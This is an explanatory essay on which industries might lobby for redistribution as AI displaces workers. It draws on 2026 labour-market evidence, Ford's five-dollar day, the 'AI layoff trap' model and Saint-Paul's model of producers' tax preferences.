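# Which industries would lobby for redistribution as AI displaces workers?

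## What would it mean for an industry to lobby for redistribution?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over much of today's paid work. Households that live on wages would then have less to spend, and businesses that depend on their spending, such as shops, landlords and carmakers, would lose revenue. Governments could replace part of the lost income through redistribution. This includes any policy that moves income to households that would otherwise have less, such as transfers, social insurance and wage floors, as well as the taxes or public ownership that fund them. Business groups have long fought such policies because companies and their owners usually bear some of the cost, but mass job losses might lead some of these groups to support redistribution.

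A supermarket chain and a maker of data-centre chips both gain from cheaper labour. But if wages vanish across the economy, only the supermarket loses customers directly, because its customers are the people who earned those wages. The chipmaker sells to cloud companies and AI developers, which keep ordering as long as they expect someone to pay for what the chips produce. On the face of it, the supermarket has a reason to ask the government to give shoppers money, and the chipmaker does not.

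The supermarket may well be cutting jobs itself, though. Suppose it replaces a cashier who earns $35,000 a year with self-checkout machines that cost $10,000 a year. The cashier's household cuts its spending by, say, $25,000, but the cut is spread over a landlord, a garage, a phone company and several rival shops. The chain loses perhaps $500 in sales and saves $25,000 in costs. Economists use the term demand externality for the sales that other firms lose because of one firm's layoffs, which that firm ignores when it decides. The economy as a whole loses less than the cashier's household does, because owners spend some of the saving, and so do shoppers if prices fall. If a chain kept its cashiers out of concern for demand, most of the benefit would go to its rivals, whereas a tax or a law can apply to all of them. So a company could automate its checkouts and lobby for transfers in the same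 year without contradicting itself.

### Who sells to whom

Consumer-facing firms such as Walmart sell mainly to households, while business-to-business firms such as the chip designer Nvidia sell mainly to other firms. Many large companies are harder to classify. Amazon's shops sell to households, but its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, rents computing power to businesses, including AI developers. If wages collapsed, the shops would lose buyers, and the cloud division might gain from the automation that put those buyers out of work. Amazon has one set of lobbyists for both, and the cloud division earns a large part of its profit.

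How much a consumer-facing firm would gain from a transfer to households depends on its capture share, the fraction of each extra dollar that becomes sales for a given firm or industry. If households spent ten cents of each extra dollar on groceries and one chain made a fifth of all grocery sales, the capture share would be 10% for the industry and 2% for the chain. This difference is one reason to consider industries as well as firms.

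### What a firm could ask for

A company lobbies for a particular benefit rather than for redistribution in general, and it cares a good deal about who pays for it.

| Policy | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfer | Gives households money they can spend anywhere | Universal basic income, a stimulus cheque |
| Earmarked transfer | Gives households a benefit good for only one kind of purchase | Food stamps, health cover, rent support |
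| Social insurance | Pays people who lose work, fall ill or retire, mostly out of contributions on wages | Unemployment insurance, state pensions |
| Minimum standard | Sets a legal floor that binds all employers | A minimum wage, a limit on hours |
| Automation tax | Charges firms for each task or job they hand to machines, and can pay for transfers | A token tax, on units of AI output, is a related proposal |
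| Public ownership of AI wealth | Gives the state shares in AI companies, whose returns it can pay out | Alaska's yearly dividend to residents does something similar with oil money |

Cash transfers come in two main designs. *Beyond Redistribution*, an essay by Liu, a law and technology fellow at Harvard, describes universal basic income as a regular, unconditional payment from the state to every citizen. The negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman developed in the 1940s, pays less as the recipient's income rises. The payment is G − ty until it reaches zero, where G is the guaranteed amount, t is the withdrawal rate and y is earnings. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, a person who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and a person who earns $24,000 receives nothing. In normal times this costs far less than paying everybody the full $12,000. In an economy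 where many people earn nothing, both designs pay each of those people the full guarantee, so they cost the same for that group.

Ryan Bourne, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the news site Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget. This is a gross figure, since a family whose taxes rise by as much as it receives adds nothing to the net cost. Even so, somebody has to pay much more tax, so lobbying over transfers becomes lobbying over the tax base, meaning what a government taxes to pay for a policy and therefore which firms bear the cost. A supermarket chain could welcome $1,000 a month for each of its shoppers if a tax on AI companies' profits paid for it, and oppose the same payment if a sales tax did. A chipmaker would object less to the sales tax. Some proposals specify both the benefit and how to fund it. Alex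 Bores, a New York State Assembly member, calls for direct payments funded by a token tax and government stakes in leading AI firms.

A firm may support one redistributive policy and oppose another, so asking whether "retail" or "tech" supports redistribution isn't useful unless the question names a policy. A grocer has an obvious interest in food stamps but a much weaker one in rent support, which a landlord would prefer. The same grocer may resist a minimum wage because it employs many low-paid people. A company that sells self-checkout machines could quietly favour a higher minimum wage, which would make its machines look cheaper by comparison, but an automation tax would harm it directly.

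The policies also differ in how effective they would be if paid work shrank. A minimum wage does not help a household where nobody has a job. Social insurance draws on payrolls, so its income would fall as claims rose. Transfers funded by taxes on profits or AI use, or by publicly owned shares, would not have that weakness, but they would take money from the firms that gained most from automation, which would have the means to resist.

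Firms that automate might still have their own motive to back transfers. Liu argues that when the state compensates people who lose their jobs, firms and investors can automate more aggressively, knowing that someone else will deal with the social consequences. She presents this as a possible effect of a basic income and cites no case in which a transfer sped up automation. But her reasoning is sound enough to complicate the simple picture of the supermarket and the chipmaker, because an AI company could support redistribution without worrying about whether its customers' customers can keep buying.

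### Words, positions and money

Some ways of supporting a policy cost a company much more than others, and a public statement costs the least. Semafor reports that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has called for a "universal high income", that Sam Altman of OpenAI endorses a similar concept, and that progressives are sceptical of such support from technology billionaires. A chief executive who praises a basic income has not committed the company to any bill, amount or tax.

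A lobbying position is more specific. The company or its trade association asks officials to pass, amend or block a particular measure, in testimony, a letter or a private meeting. Industries mostly act through associations, which can take a position only if their members broadly agree. If large retailers want a higher wage floor and small ones oppose it, their association may keep quiet because its members are split, not because they are indifferent.

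Money spent is the hardest evidence to fake, but it is easy to misread. Companies that lobby the US federal government must report each quarter how much they spent in total and which bills and issues they worked on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each issue. If a retailer's filing lists a food-stamp bill, it shows only that the retailer cares about the bill. Finding out what the retailer wanted requires matching the filing with a letter or a witness statement. The case for calling an industry a supporter of redistribution is strongest when all this evidence is consistent and the industry keeps pushing after it learns that it will pay part of the cost.

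An industry's motive also matters. Its support is strategic if it backs a policy only because the likely alternative is worse. For example, an AI company that expects a heavy tax on its output might endorse a light one. Scholars disagree about how much of employers' past support for social legislation was strategic.

Firms can influence governments with or without lobbying. Instrumental power is influence through lobbying, donations and personal access, as when a supermarket chain sends its managers to talk to legislators about food stamps. Structural power comes from governments' fear that firms will invest elsewhere. A chipmaker that can choose between countries for its next plant has this power even if it never contacts a legislator, whereas a supermarket has to stay where its shoppers live.

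### How far displacement had gone by late 2026

Consumer industries had not yet lost many customers because of AI. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could do or help with. The paper found no sign of economy-wide displacement.

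Young workers were the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's best-known figure. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, with little change in how many left, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

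Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap narrows once they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample also leans towards larger firms and underrepresents retail and restaurants. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they write that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. Even if AI explains all of it, few retailers would notice the missing wages in their sales, because workers of that age are a small and low-paid part of the labour force.

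Evidence from elsewhere is similar or weaker. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending as well, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Canada's national statistics agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI remained modest.

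Labour's share of national income is a poor measure of displacement, though it is the one commentators cite most often. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The official annual share was 49.5% in 1929, peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and was 51.7% in 2022, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, so 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929. Nearly seven of the roughly nine points lost since the peak were lost before ChatGPT could have had any effect. A separate measure, which compares pay with output and goes back to 1947, also reached its lowest level in 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. GDN Online, a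 news site, attributes the long decline to factors such as weaker unions and globalisation.

Pay can also rise while labor's share of national income falls. International Business Times points out that profits have grown much faster than wages. A supermarket depends on how much money its shoppers have, whatever share of national income that is, and so far they still have money to spend.

Whether industries would lobby for redistribution as AI displaces workers is therefore a question about what would happen if losses were much larger than any economists had measured by late 2026. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had described one possible future with a very large population of "unemployable" workers, although he also suggested that AI could help jobseekers. Bourne thinks this prospect is speculative.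 He argues from comparative advantage that even if machines become better at everything, people will shift to the work in which machines' lead over them is smallest. His argument supports the view that there will be jobs, but it does not guarantee what they will pay, which is what matters to firms that sell to households.

Rough arithmetic shows what "much larger" could mean. US national income is about $33 trillion a year, of which pay and benefits make up a little over $16 trillion. If AI removed a tenth of that $16 trillion and nothing replaced it, households would lose about $1.6 trillion a year. Bourne's $1,000 a month for everyone would more than make up the total, but a person who had lost a $60,000 job would get back only $12,000. That might satisfy a discount grocer but probably not a car dealer.

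Nobody can yet observe how companies lobby in an economy like that. The closest evidence comes from economic models of what firms gain when their customers have more money, the behavior of employers who backed or accepted social legislation from 1833 onwards, and what companies have asked governments for since 2025.

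## Does a firm gain when its customers are given money?

A firm gains from a transfer to its customers if the extra profit it earns from them is larger than its share of the tax that pays for the transfer. The extra profit is roughly the amount the government pays out, times the fraction that households spend, times the firm's share of that spending, times its profit margin on extra sales.

Suppose the government raises $100 billion in tax and gives it to households, which spend 90% of it. A large supermarket chain takes in 5% of that spending, or $4.5 billion, and keeps 10% of those sales, or $450 million, as profit. If the chain pays 1% of the tax, its bill is $1 billion, so it loses $550 million and has good reason to oppose the plan. If AI companies pay the whole tax, the chain gains $450 million and has good reason to support the plan.

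The size of the payment does not affect whether the chain gains or loses, because doubling the transfer doubles both the extra profit and the tax bill. The chain gains if its share of the tax is below 0.45% (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.10), and that share depends mostly on the tax base. The table repeats the calculation for four tax bases. The tax shares are invented, but they fit a big grocer that employs many people and uses little AI.

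| What the government taxes | Chain's share of the tax | Chain's tax bill | Chain's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls | 2% | $2 billion | −$1.55 billion |
| Company profits | 1% | $1 billion | −$550 million |
| AI output, per token | 0.2% | $200 million | +$250 million |
| AI companies' profits | 0% | $0 | +$450 million |

The answer also depends on the profit margin on extra sales, which is usually higher than a firm's average margin because rent and most staff cost the same whether or not a few more shoppers come in. At a 25% margin, the extra profit would be $1.125 billion, and the chain would gain even if it paid 1% of the tax.

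The people who pay the tax are customers too. If rich households paid it and cut their spending by 40 cents for each dollar of tax, and 2% of that lost spending would have gone to the chain, the chain would lose $80 million in profit. A sales tax would cost the chain far more, since shoppers would pay part of their new money in tax when they bought things.

A tax base can also shrink after a law passes, as the base for payroll contributions would if jobs disappeared. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a state that supports workers displaced by automation. If the state relies on income tax alone, public net worth settles at a low level. If it also taxes the gains from automation, it can pay for the transfers and rebuild a public investment fund worth more than twice the economy's output. The exact figures depend on the simulation's settings, but the mechanism is simple and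 plausible. If a supermarket accepts a scheme funded by wage taxes, the government may need another source of money a few years later.

### Ford's five-dollar day

A firm can also give its customers money directly, by raising its own workers' pay. According to a popular story, Henry Ford did this in January 1914, when he raised the minimum daily pay at his car factory from about $2.34 to $5 so that his workers could afford his cars.

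Ford could not have recovered the cost of its raise by selling more cars to its own workers. Raff and Summers (1986) report in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* that the company expected the raise to cost $10 million in 1914, about half of its forecast profit, and that profits had been running at 31% of sales. Even if the workers had spent every extra dollar on Fords, the company would have earned back only about $3.1 million. The margin on extra cars may have been higher than 31%, but it would have had to be 100% to cover the raise, which is impossible.

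Ford's production figures lead to the same conclusion. The company had about 14,000 workers in 1913 and built 248,307 cars. A Model T cost $550 in 1914. If every worker had bought one that year, their purchases would have equaled less than 6% of 1913 output and earned Ford about $2.4 million in profit. To recover $10 million, Ford would have had to sell about 59,000 extra cars, more than four per worker, when one car cost roughly a third of a year's pay at the new rate. In *On Henry Ford and his $5 a day*, the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, also rejects the story and calls the workforce's spending power "entirely marginal".

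Ford's actual problem was that his workers kept leaving. In 1913, 50,448 people left a workforce that averaged 13,623, a turnover rate of 370%. The rate fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915. Absenteeism fell from 10% on a day in October 1913 to 2.5% a year later. Ford later called the raise "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40 to 70% after the raise. Profits rose from $27.1 million in 1913 to $31.8 million in 1914, even though the company cut the price of the car.

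It is less clear how the raise cut costs. A new worker could learn most jobs in minutes, so Raff and Summers calculate that savings on training repaid only about 6% of the raise's cost, or 19% on the most favourable figures. A recession had also made people reluctant to quit. Raff and Summers put more weight on effort and discipline: workers who could not earn $5 anywhere else put up with faster assembly lines. In a later article, *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, Raff found that theories in which higher pay raises output did not plausibly explain the policy. The proposed explanations differ over which labour problem Ford was solving, but none depends on workers buying cars.

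Nearly all of Ford's customers were paid by someone else. His sales would have benefited if every other employer had raised wages, but his own raise did little to make them do so. The treasurer of another Detroit car maker told a newspaper that men Ford could not hire would have to work elsewhere "at the prevailing wage".

### The layoff trap

Layoffs reduce workers' income, the opposite of Ford's raise, and the supermarket in the earlier example had little reason not to replace its cashier. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) work out what happens when every firm in a market faces that choice at once.

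In their model, a sector has N identical firms, and each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to hand to AI. Each automated task puts one worker out of a job and saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes ℓ of spending from the sector, where ℓ is the wage times the fraction of income that workers spend in the sector times the fraction of the lost income that no new job or benefit replaces. Firms split the sector's sales equally, so the firm that lays off the worker loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

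Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate. The number k measures how fast that cost climbs. A firm stops when one more task would cost as much as it saves, which happens when the automated fraction of its tasks is

(s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop earlier, at

(s − ℓ) / k

The difference between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss itself, and it grows with the number of firms.

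One of the paper's examples has seven firms. AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost income. In units of one wage, with k equal to 1, the saving per automated task (s) is 0.70, and the sector's lost sales per automated task (ℓ) are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Each firm bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05, so it automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn most at 35%. With very many firms, the automation rate rises to 70%, twice the jointly best rate.

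Applying the paper's profit formula to the same numbers shows how much the firms lose by competing. If all seven stopped after replacing 35% of their workers, each would earn more than it did before automation, by about 6.1% of its original wage bill. At 65%, the gain is only 1.6%. With a very large number of firms, each replaces 70% of its workers and earns exactly what it did before automation. Workers' total income falls by about 25% if firms stop at 35%, and by about 46% if they go on to 65%.

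Even firms that foresee the lost sales will lay people off, because that is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. A firm that kept its staff would still lose sales when the others laid people off, and it would not save on wages.

### Which policies change the outcome

A firm might try to keep workers spending by sharing its profits with them. In the example, workers spend 50 cents of each shared dollar in the sector, and a seventh of that, about 7 cents, returns to the firm that shared it, so no firm would do this voluntarily. Even a law requiring all seven firms to give their entire profits to workers would narrow the gap from 30 percentage points to 26.

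An agreement among the firms would work better if it held. If six of the seven set their rate together, they would choose 40%. But each could earn more by breaking the agreement, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that rivals cannot easily check how much of a firm's work AI does.

An automation tax changes how much a firm chooses to automate. The right tax per automated task is the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 0.30 of a wage in the example. This cuts the firm's saving per task from 0.70 to 0.40 of a wage, so it automates only 35% of its tasks.

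A basic income does not change how much firms automate. Everyone receives the same cheque whether or not they have a job, so a layoff still removes 0.35 of a wage from the sector, and each firm still automates 65%. A tax on profits makes no difference either, since the level of automation that maximises a firm's profit also maximises the 80% it keeps after tax. But benefits that go only to people who lose their jobs would shrink the gap from 30 points to about 17 if they raised the replaced share of lost income from 30% to 60%.

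How much firms automate is a separate question from what they would lobby for. In the model, a basic income funded from outside the sector raises every firm's profit, because households spend part of it in the sector.

Firms' interest in the automation tax depends on where the revenue goes. In the example, each firm would pay tax equal to 10.5% of its original wage bill. If the government returned all of it to the firms in equal amounts, each would end up with the full 6.1% gain. If the government kept it, each would be 4.4% worse off than before automation. With no tax, each would be 1.6% better off. If the government paid the revenue to households as a dividend and they spent half of it in the sector, each firm would be about 0.9% better off, slightly less than with no tax. On these numbers, firms would welcome a binding cap on automation or a tax rebated to them, but would narrowly oppose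 an automation tax that paid for redistribution.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model has one sector, one period and identical firms. Wages are fixed, and owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the gap survives:

- **Owners' spending.** If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the gap in the example would narrow from 30 points to 26.
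- **Wages.** Layoffs push wages down, which makes AI less attractive. The gap closes only if wages fall almost to the cost of the AI, and by then workers have little to spend anyway.
- **Better AI.** If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to win sales from its rivals by automating. They all try it, the gains cancel, and the gap widens.
- **New firms.** Letting firms enter the market does not remove the gap. A basic income could even widen it, because higher profits attract more firms and each then bears a smaller share of the loss.

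Another assumption, that the sector's output is fixed, matters more for a company deciding how to lobby. It means that when spending falls, prices fall, and each lost dollar of sales is a lost dollar of profit. The supermarket chain, by contrast, buys less stock when it sells less. If a firm lost only 10 cents of profit on each lost dollar of sales, it would bear a tenth of the loss, and suppliers and their workers would bear the rest. The jointly best rate in the example would then be 66.5%, barely below the 69.5% that firms would choose by themselves. The trap should therefore be most costly to firms whose expenses stay the same when customers disappear, such as cinemas and phone networks.

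The single sector is also hard to match to a real industry. Few industries take in half of their own workers' income, so the sector would have to represent nearly all consumer businesses. It would then contain thousands of firms, each bearing almost none of the loss it causes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more sectors would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one would cut sales in all. Their argument requires total spending on ordinary goods to fall, and economists disagree about whether it would.

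Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, object that the model covers only one period. In their example, two people and an AI system trade over many rounds. The first person gets 20 times as much value from buying from the AI as from the second person, but the AI never spends the money with either of them. A patient buyer does better by buying from the other person, because the money comes back. This holds only if the buyer values the next round at more than about 97% of the current one. With only two people, each can also count on getting the money back, whereas a shop with thousands of rivals cannot. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that trading over many rounds would solve the problem for firms, because automation is costly to reverse and a firm that waits loses market share.

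Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* (2026) that by defining basic income as a constant, the model guarantees that it cannot affect layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves warn that their result does not apply to every design. Santens also argues that a secure income would help people retrain, hold out for better jobs or start businesses, which would replace more of their lost income and so shrink the trap. He cites a study by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that Alaska's yearly dividend left overall employment unchanged and increased part-time work. The study eases the concern that people would give up work, but it does not show that cash helps laid-off workers get better-paid jobs, as his argument requires.

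He is more convincing when he says that the tax and the payment belong together. Under the negative income tax described earlier, with a $12,000 guarantee and a 50% withdrawal rate, a person who loses a $20,000 job receives $10,000 more than before, or half the lost income. A person who loses a $60,000 job receives $12,000 more, or a fifth. Because the payment replaces part of the lost income, it would reduce layoffs in the model. A basic income paid for by an income tax works in a similar way, because people who lose their jobs stop paying the tax.

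No one has yet observed the trap in the data. Evidence for it would be profits falling during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough to cause this, and they present the trap as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

### From the trap to lobbying

If firms did fall into the trap, they would have a reason to want a law. In the seven-firm example, a binding limit of 35% would raise each firm's profit by 4.5% of its original wage bill, or $45 million for a firm that once paid $1 billion in wages.

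Lobbying also has a free-rider problem, because a firm that pays for a campaign shares the benefits with rivals that paid nothing. But the problem is milder, since a campaign costs far less than forgoing automation. Any one of the seven firms could pay for a $10 million campaign alone and still come out well ahead. If 1,000 small firms stood to gain $300,000 each, none would pay for that campaign alone, so they would need a trade association that could make members contribute.

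The theory is harder to use as a guide to politics because the gap between what firms do and what would benefit them all is widest in industries with many small competitors, where each firm has the least reason to pay for a campaign. Transfers raise the same problem. The supermarket chain that would earn $450 million from a $100 billion payment could justify a large lobbying budget, but a corner shop that would earn $450 has little reason even to write to its representative.

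## Which producers need a broad middle class?

The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model are identical, so they all lose when households have less to spend. In practice, a family that loses half its income puts off buying a car but keeps buying bread, so a carmaker has more reason than a flour miller to care about what replaces lost wages. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025), the economist Gilles Saint-Paul works out what each kind of producer would lobby for.

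Saint-Paul borrows the mechanism from research on how countries industrialise. In *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) start from the fact that a factory must sell a lot to recover its set-up costs. If foreign trade is expensive, it has to sell to buyers at home. Growth in farming or exports can provide the income, but the income must reach enough people to create demand for many different goods. In Saint-Paul's model, this process runs in reverse. AI leaves income spread across fewer people, and some mass production is no longer profitable.

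### A shopping list in a fixed order

Everyone in the model buys one unit of each good, in the same order of need, until their money runs out. A good's rank j is its place in that order, so flour might have rank 0.2 and a family car rank 1.25. Saint-Paul calls the goods that everybody can afford on an ordinary wage "necessities" and the goods beyond them "luxuries". "Luxuries" is misleading because it covers washing machines and restaurant meals as well as yachts, and "middle-class goods" is closer to what he means.

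There are two ways to make each good. Anyone can use the old method, which costs cO per unit in ordinary labour. One owner controls the modern method, which costs only cN per unit but also needs a team of skilled staff, whatever the output. The owner cannot charge more than cO, because makers using the old method would undercut it, and has no reason to charge less, because nobody wants a second unit. So the price is cO, and the modern method pays if

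number of buyers × (cO − cN) ≥ cost of the skilled team

Skilled staff are the buyers of middle-class goods because they earn more than other people, and many of them have jobs that depend on those goods.

A numerical example illustrates this circle. Let the ordinary wage be 1, the old unit cost 1, the new unit cost 0.5 and the population 1. Suppose 40% of people have skilled jobs before AI and earn 1.5, so they can buy goods up to rank 1.5, while everyone else can buy only up to rank 1. Skilled staff then receive 0.2 in extra pay (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.133 per good when spread over all goods up to rank 1.5. A necessity producer sells to everybody and earns 0.5 − 0.133 = 0.367. A middle-class producer sells to 40% of people and earns 0.2 − 0.133 = 0.067.

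AI then takes over the work of the skilled teams. Each owner saves 0.133, but skilled pay disappears. Everyone has an income of 1, and only the owners buy anything beyond rank 1. Necessity producers now earn 0.5 on each good and middle-class producers earn nothing. Total profit rises from 0.4 to 0.5, although a third of the mass-produced goods have disappeared.

### How much tax each producer would want

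Suppose the government taxes profits and pays the money out as an equal basic income. At a tax rate of τ, with ordinary income l, people can buy goods up to rank

l / (cO(1 − τ) + τcN)

In the example this is 1 / (1 − 0.5τ), so a tax of τ = 40% extends sales from rank 1 to rank 1.25. The payment is 0.25 per person, while 40% of the original profit of 0.5 would be only 0.2. The payment is larger because people spend the first 0.2 on goods that had no mass market before, and the government also taxes the new profits from those goods.

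The tax lowers each necessity producer's profit from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises each newly viable producer's profit from 0 to 0.3.

| | Goods people can afford | Profit of a necessity producer | Profit of the producer at rank 1.25 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI banned | Up to rank 1.5 for skilled staff, rank 1 for others | 0.367 | 0.067 | 0.400 |
| AI, no tax | Up to rank 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
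| AI, 40% profit tax | Up to rank 1.25 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.375 |

Total profit falls because, for each dollar of tax they pay, producers get back only their margin on the extra sales. That margin is 50 cents here, and it is less than a dollar whenever production costs anything. Producers as a group therefore cannot gain from a transfer they fund themselves, even though they receive every cent that households spend. The supermarket chain in the earlier example could gain because other companies paid most of the tax.

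A middle-class producer wants a tax just high enough for people to afford its good, since anything more would only eat into its profit. For the producer of good j, the preferred rate is

cO / (cO − cN) − l / (j(cO − cN))

If the result is negative, the producer wants no tax. If it is above the highest rate the state can collect, the producer wants a higher tax than is feasible. In the example, the formula simplifies to 2 − 2/j. The producer at rank 1 wants no tax, the one at 1.25 wants 40%, and the one at 1.5 wants 67%, which would leave it a profit of 0.167. The producer at rank 2 wants 100%, which would leave it no profit.

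### One decisive producer, or an auction

Saint-Paul assumes that owners, whom he calls oligarchs, hold all the political power, and he compares two ways in which they might use it.

Under the first rule, a single producer decides, much as the median voter decides an election. A producer of necessities chooses AI and no tax. A producer of the good at rank 1.25 chooses AI and a 40% tax. It prefers this to a ban on AI, which Saint-Paul calls "post-Fordism", because everybody can buy its good with the basic income, but only the skilled 40% can under a ban. Its profit is 0.3 with AI and the tax, and 0.067 under a ban.

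The ban becomes attractive if the state cannot collect enough tax. With a tax ceiling of 20%, people could buy goods only up to rank 1.11, and the producer at 1.25 would have no mass market. It would rather keep the skilled jobs and the modest profit that comes with them. Saint-Paul proves that, with only two skill levels, a binding ceiling is the only reason to prefer a ban. With many levels his proof is incomplete, but he found no exception in a large number of numerical cases. He also mentions that a ban may be easier to enforce, since a company can dodge a profit tax but has to pay its staff to produce anything.

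The second rule is competitive lobbying. Each producer offers the policymaker a payment for each possible decision, and the policymaker, who cares only about money, picks the one that pays the most. Producers will bid up to what a decision is worth to them, so the winning policy is the one that gives producers the highest total profit. If the choice is between no tax and a 40% tax, necessity producers would lose a total of 0.2 from the tax and newly viable producers would gain 0.075. The necessity producers outbid them, and the same happens at every positive rate, so redistribution falls to zero.

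They also win the contest over whether to allow AI, as long as no tax will follow. They gain 0.133 from allowing it, while the middle-class producers lose 0.033.

The sides change if everyone expects heavy redistribution, for instance because of popular pressure. In the example, this happens above a tax of one third, the rate that pays households the same 0.2 that skilled staff would have earned under a ban. With an expected tax of 40%, producers of necessities such as bread lobby against AI to avoid paying for a basic income, while producers between ranks 1 and 1.25 lobby for it because the tax will bring them customers. The ban wins narrowly, since total profit is 0.4 with it and 0.375 without it.

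Saint-Paul qualifies this result because owners may value keeping a business alive beyond the profit it makes, and more businesses survive under a ban. In the example, producers would pay enough to keep the ban if each surviving business were worth an extra 0.2 to its owner, which is 40% of the profit on a good that everybody buys. If AI went ahead, redistribution would still be zero unless the extra value exceeded 0.5. Such extra value is more plausible for a family firm, or for a chief executive who wants to keep the job, than for shareholders who can sell and invest in something else.

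### Would grocers lead the campaign?

In the model, grocers have much less to lose than makers of cars and furniture, so they are unlikely to lead a campaign for redistribution. Poor people spend much of their money on food, but people buy food first with whatever income they have, so a grocer keeps its customers as long as wages cover the food bill.

American spending data support a weaker version of this. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*, the poorest fifth of households spent an average of $5,498 on food in 2024, a third of their pre-tax income. The richest fifth had about 16 times the income but spent three times as much on food.

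But food is not a pure necessity in Saint-Paul's sense, which would sell equally well to poor and middling households. Households in the middle fifth spent $9,097 each on food, and those in the poorest fifth spent 40% less. The gap in total spending was not much wider, at 45% ($37,935 a year against $68,983), according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). If middle-income households sank to the level of the poorest, food sellers might therefore lose nearly as large a share of their sales as the average business. This comparison overstates the danger to grocers, because poorer households tend to be smaller and because restaurant meals and other food away from home make up almost two fifths of the average food budget. Still, a supermarket that sells steak as well as flour has more interest in a broad middle class than the model implies.

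Discount chains may have less reason to lobby for redistribution. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that Dollar General and Dollar Tree beat sales expectations in August as lower-income shoppers looked for bargains. The model leaves out such switching because each good comes in a single version. A discounter could gain from a moderate fall in incomes and lose from a collapse, so it would have little reason to lobby until it expected a collapse.

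Retailers would probably not lobby as one bloc. Among companies that pay the same tax rate, those selling things that households stop buying when money is short, such as new cars and holidays, would gain the most from a transfer.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The model is pure theory, and one of its stronger assumptions is that owners spread their spending so thinly across goods that it can't support mass production of any of them. In reality, rich households buy a lot of the same things. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) compares estimates of how much of American consumer spending comes from the top tenth of earners. The official household survey puts the share at 23%, an experimental government method at about 26%, and Moody's Analytics at more than 45%, which critics consider implausible. Even the lowest estimate could support plenty of airlines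 and restaurants. But many of these households live on the high salaries that AI removes in the model. A household enters the top fifth at about $160,000 a year, which two professionals can earn between them. Their spending today is therefore weak evidence that owners could replace the middle class as customers.

Saint-Paul also assumes that no newcomer can copy the owners' AI methods, so prices stay at cO and the owners keep everything they save. If competition pushed prices down to the new unit cost of 0.5, an income of 1 would buy goods up to rank 2 without any tax. Households would need much less redistribution, and the owners would have no profit left to tax or to spend on lobbying.

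He gives owners all the power partly because he thinks this is realistic and partly to isolate the question of whether business would ever impose costs on itself. Workers would vote for a profit tax because they would receive the money. He suggests that a decisive producer further along the list can stand in for some influence by workers, because both want higher incomes for ordinary people. The model leaves out the possibility that owners facing popular pressure might turn to repression.

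The lobbying contest also leaves out the free-rider problem by assuming that every profitable producer bids what the outcome is worth to it. In reality, a few large carmakers might out-lobby thousands of small food companies that together have more profit at stake.

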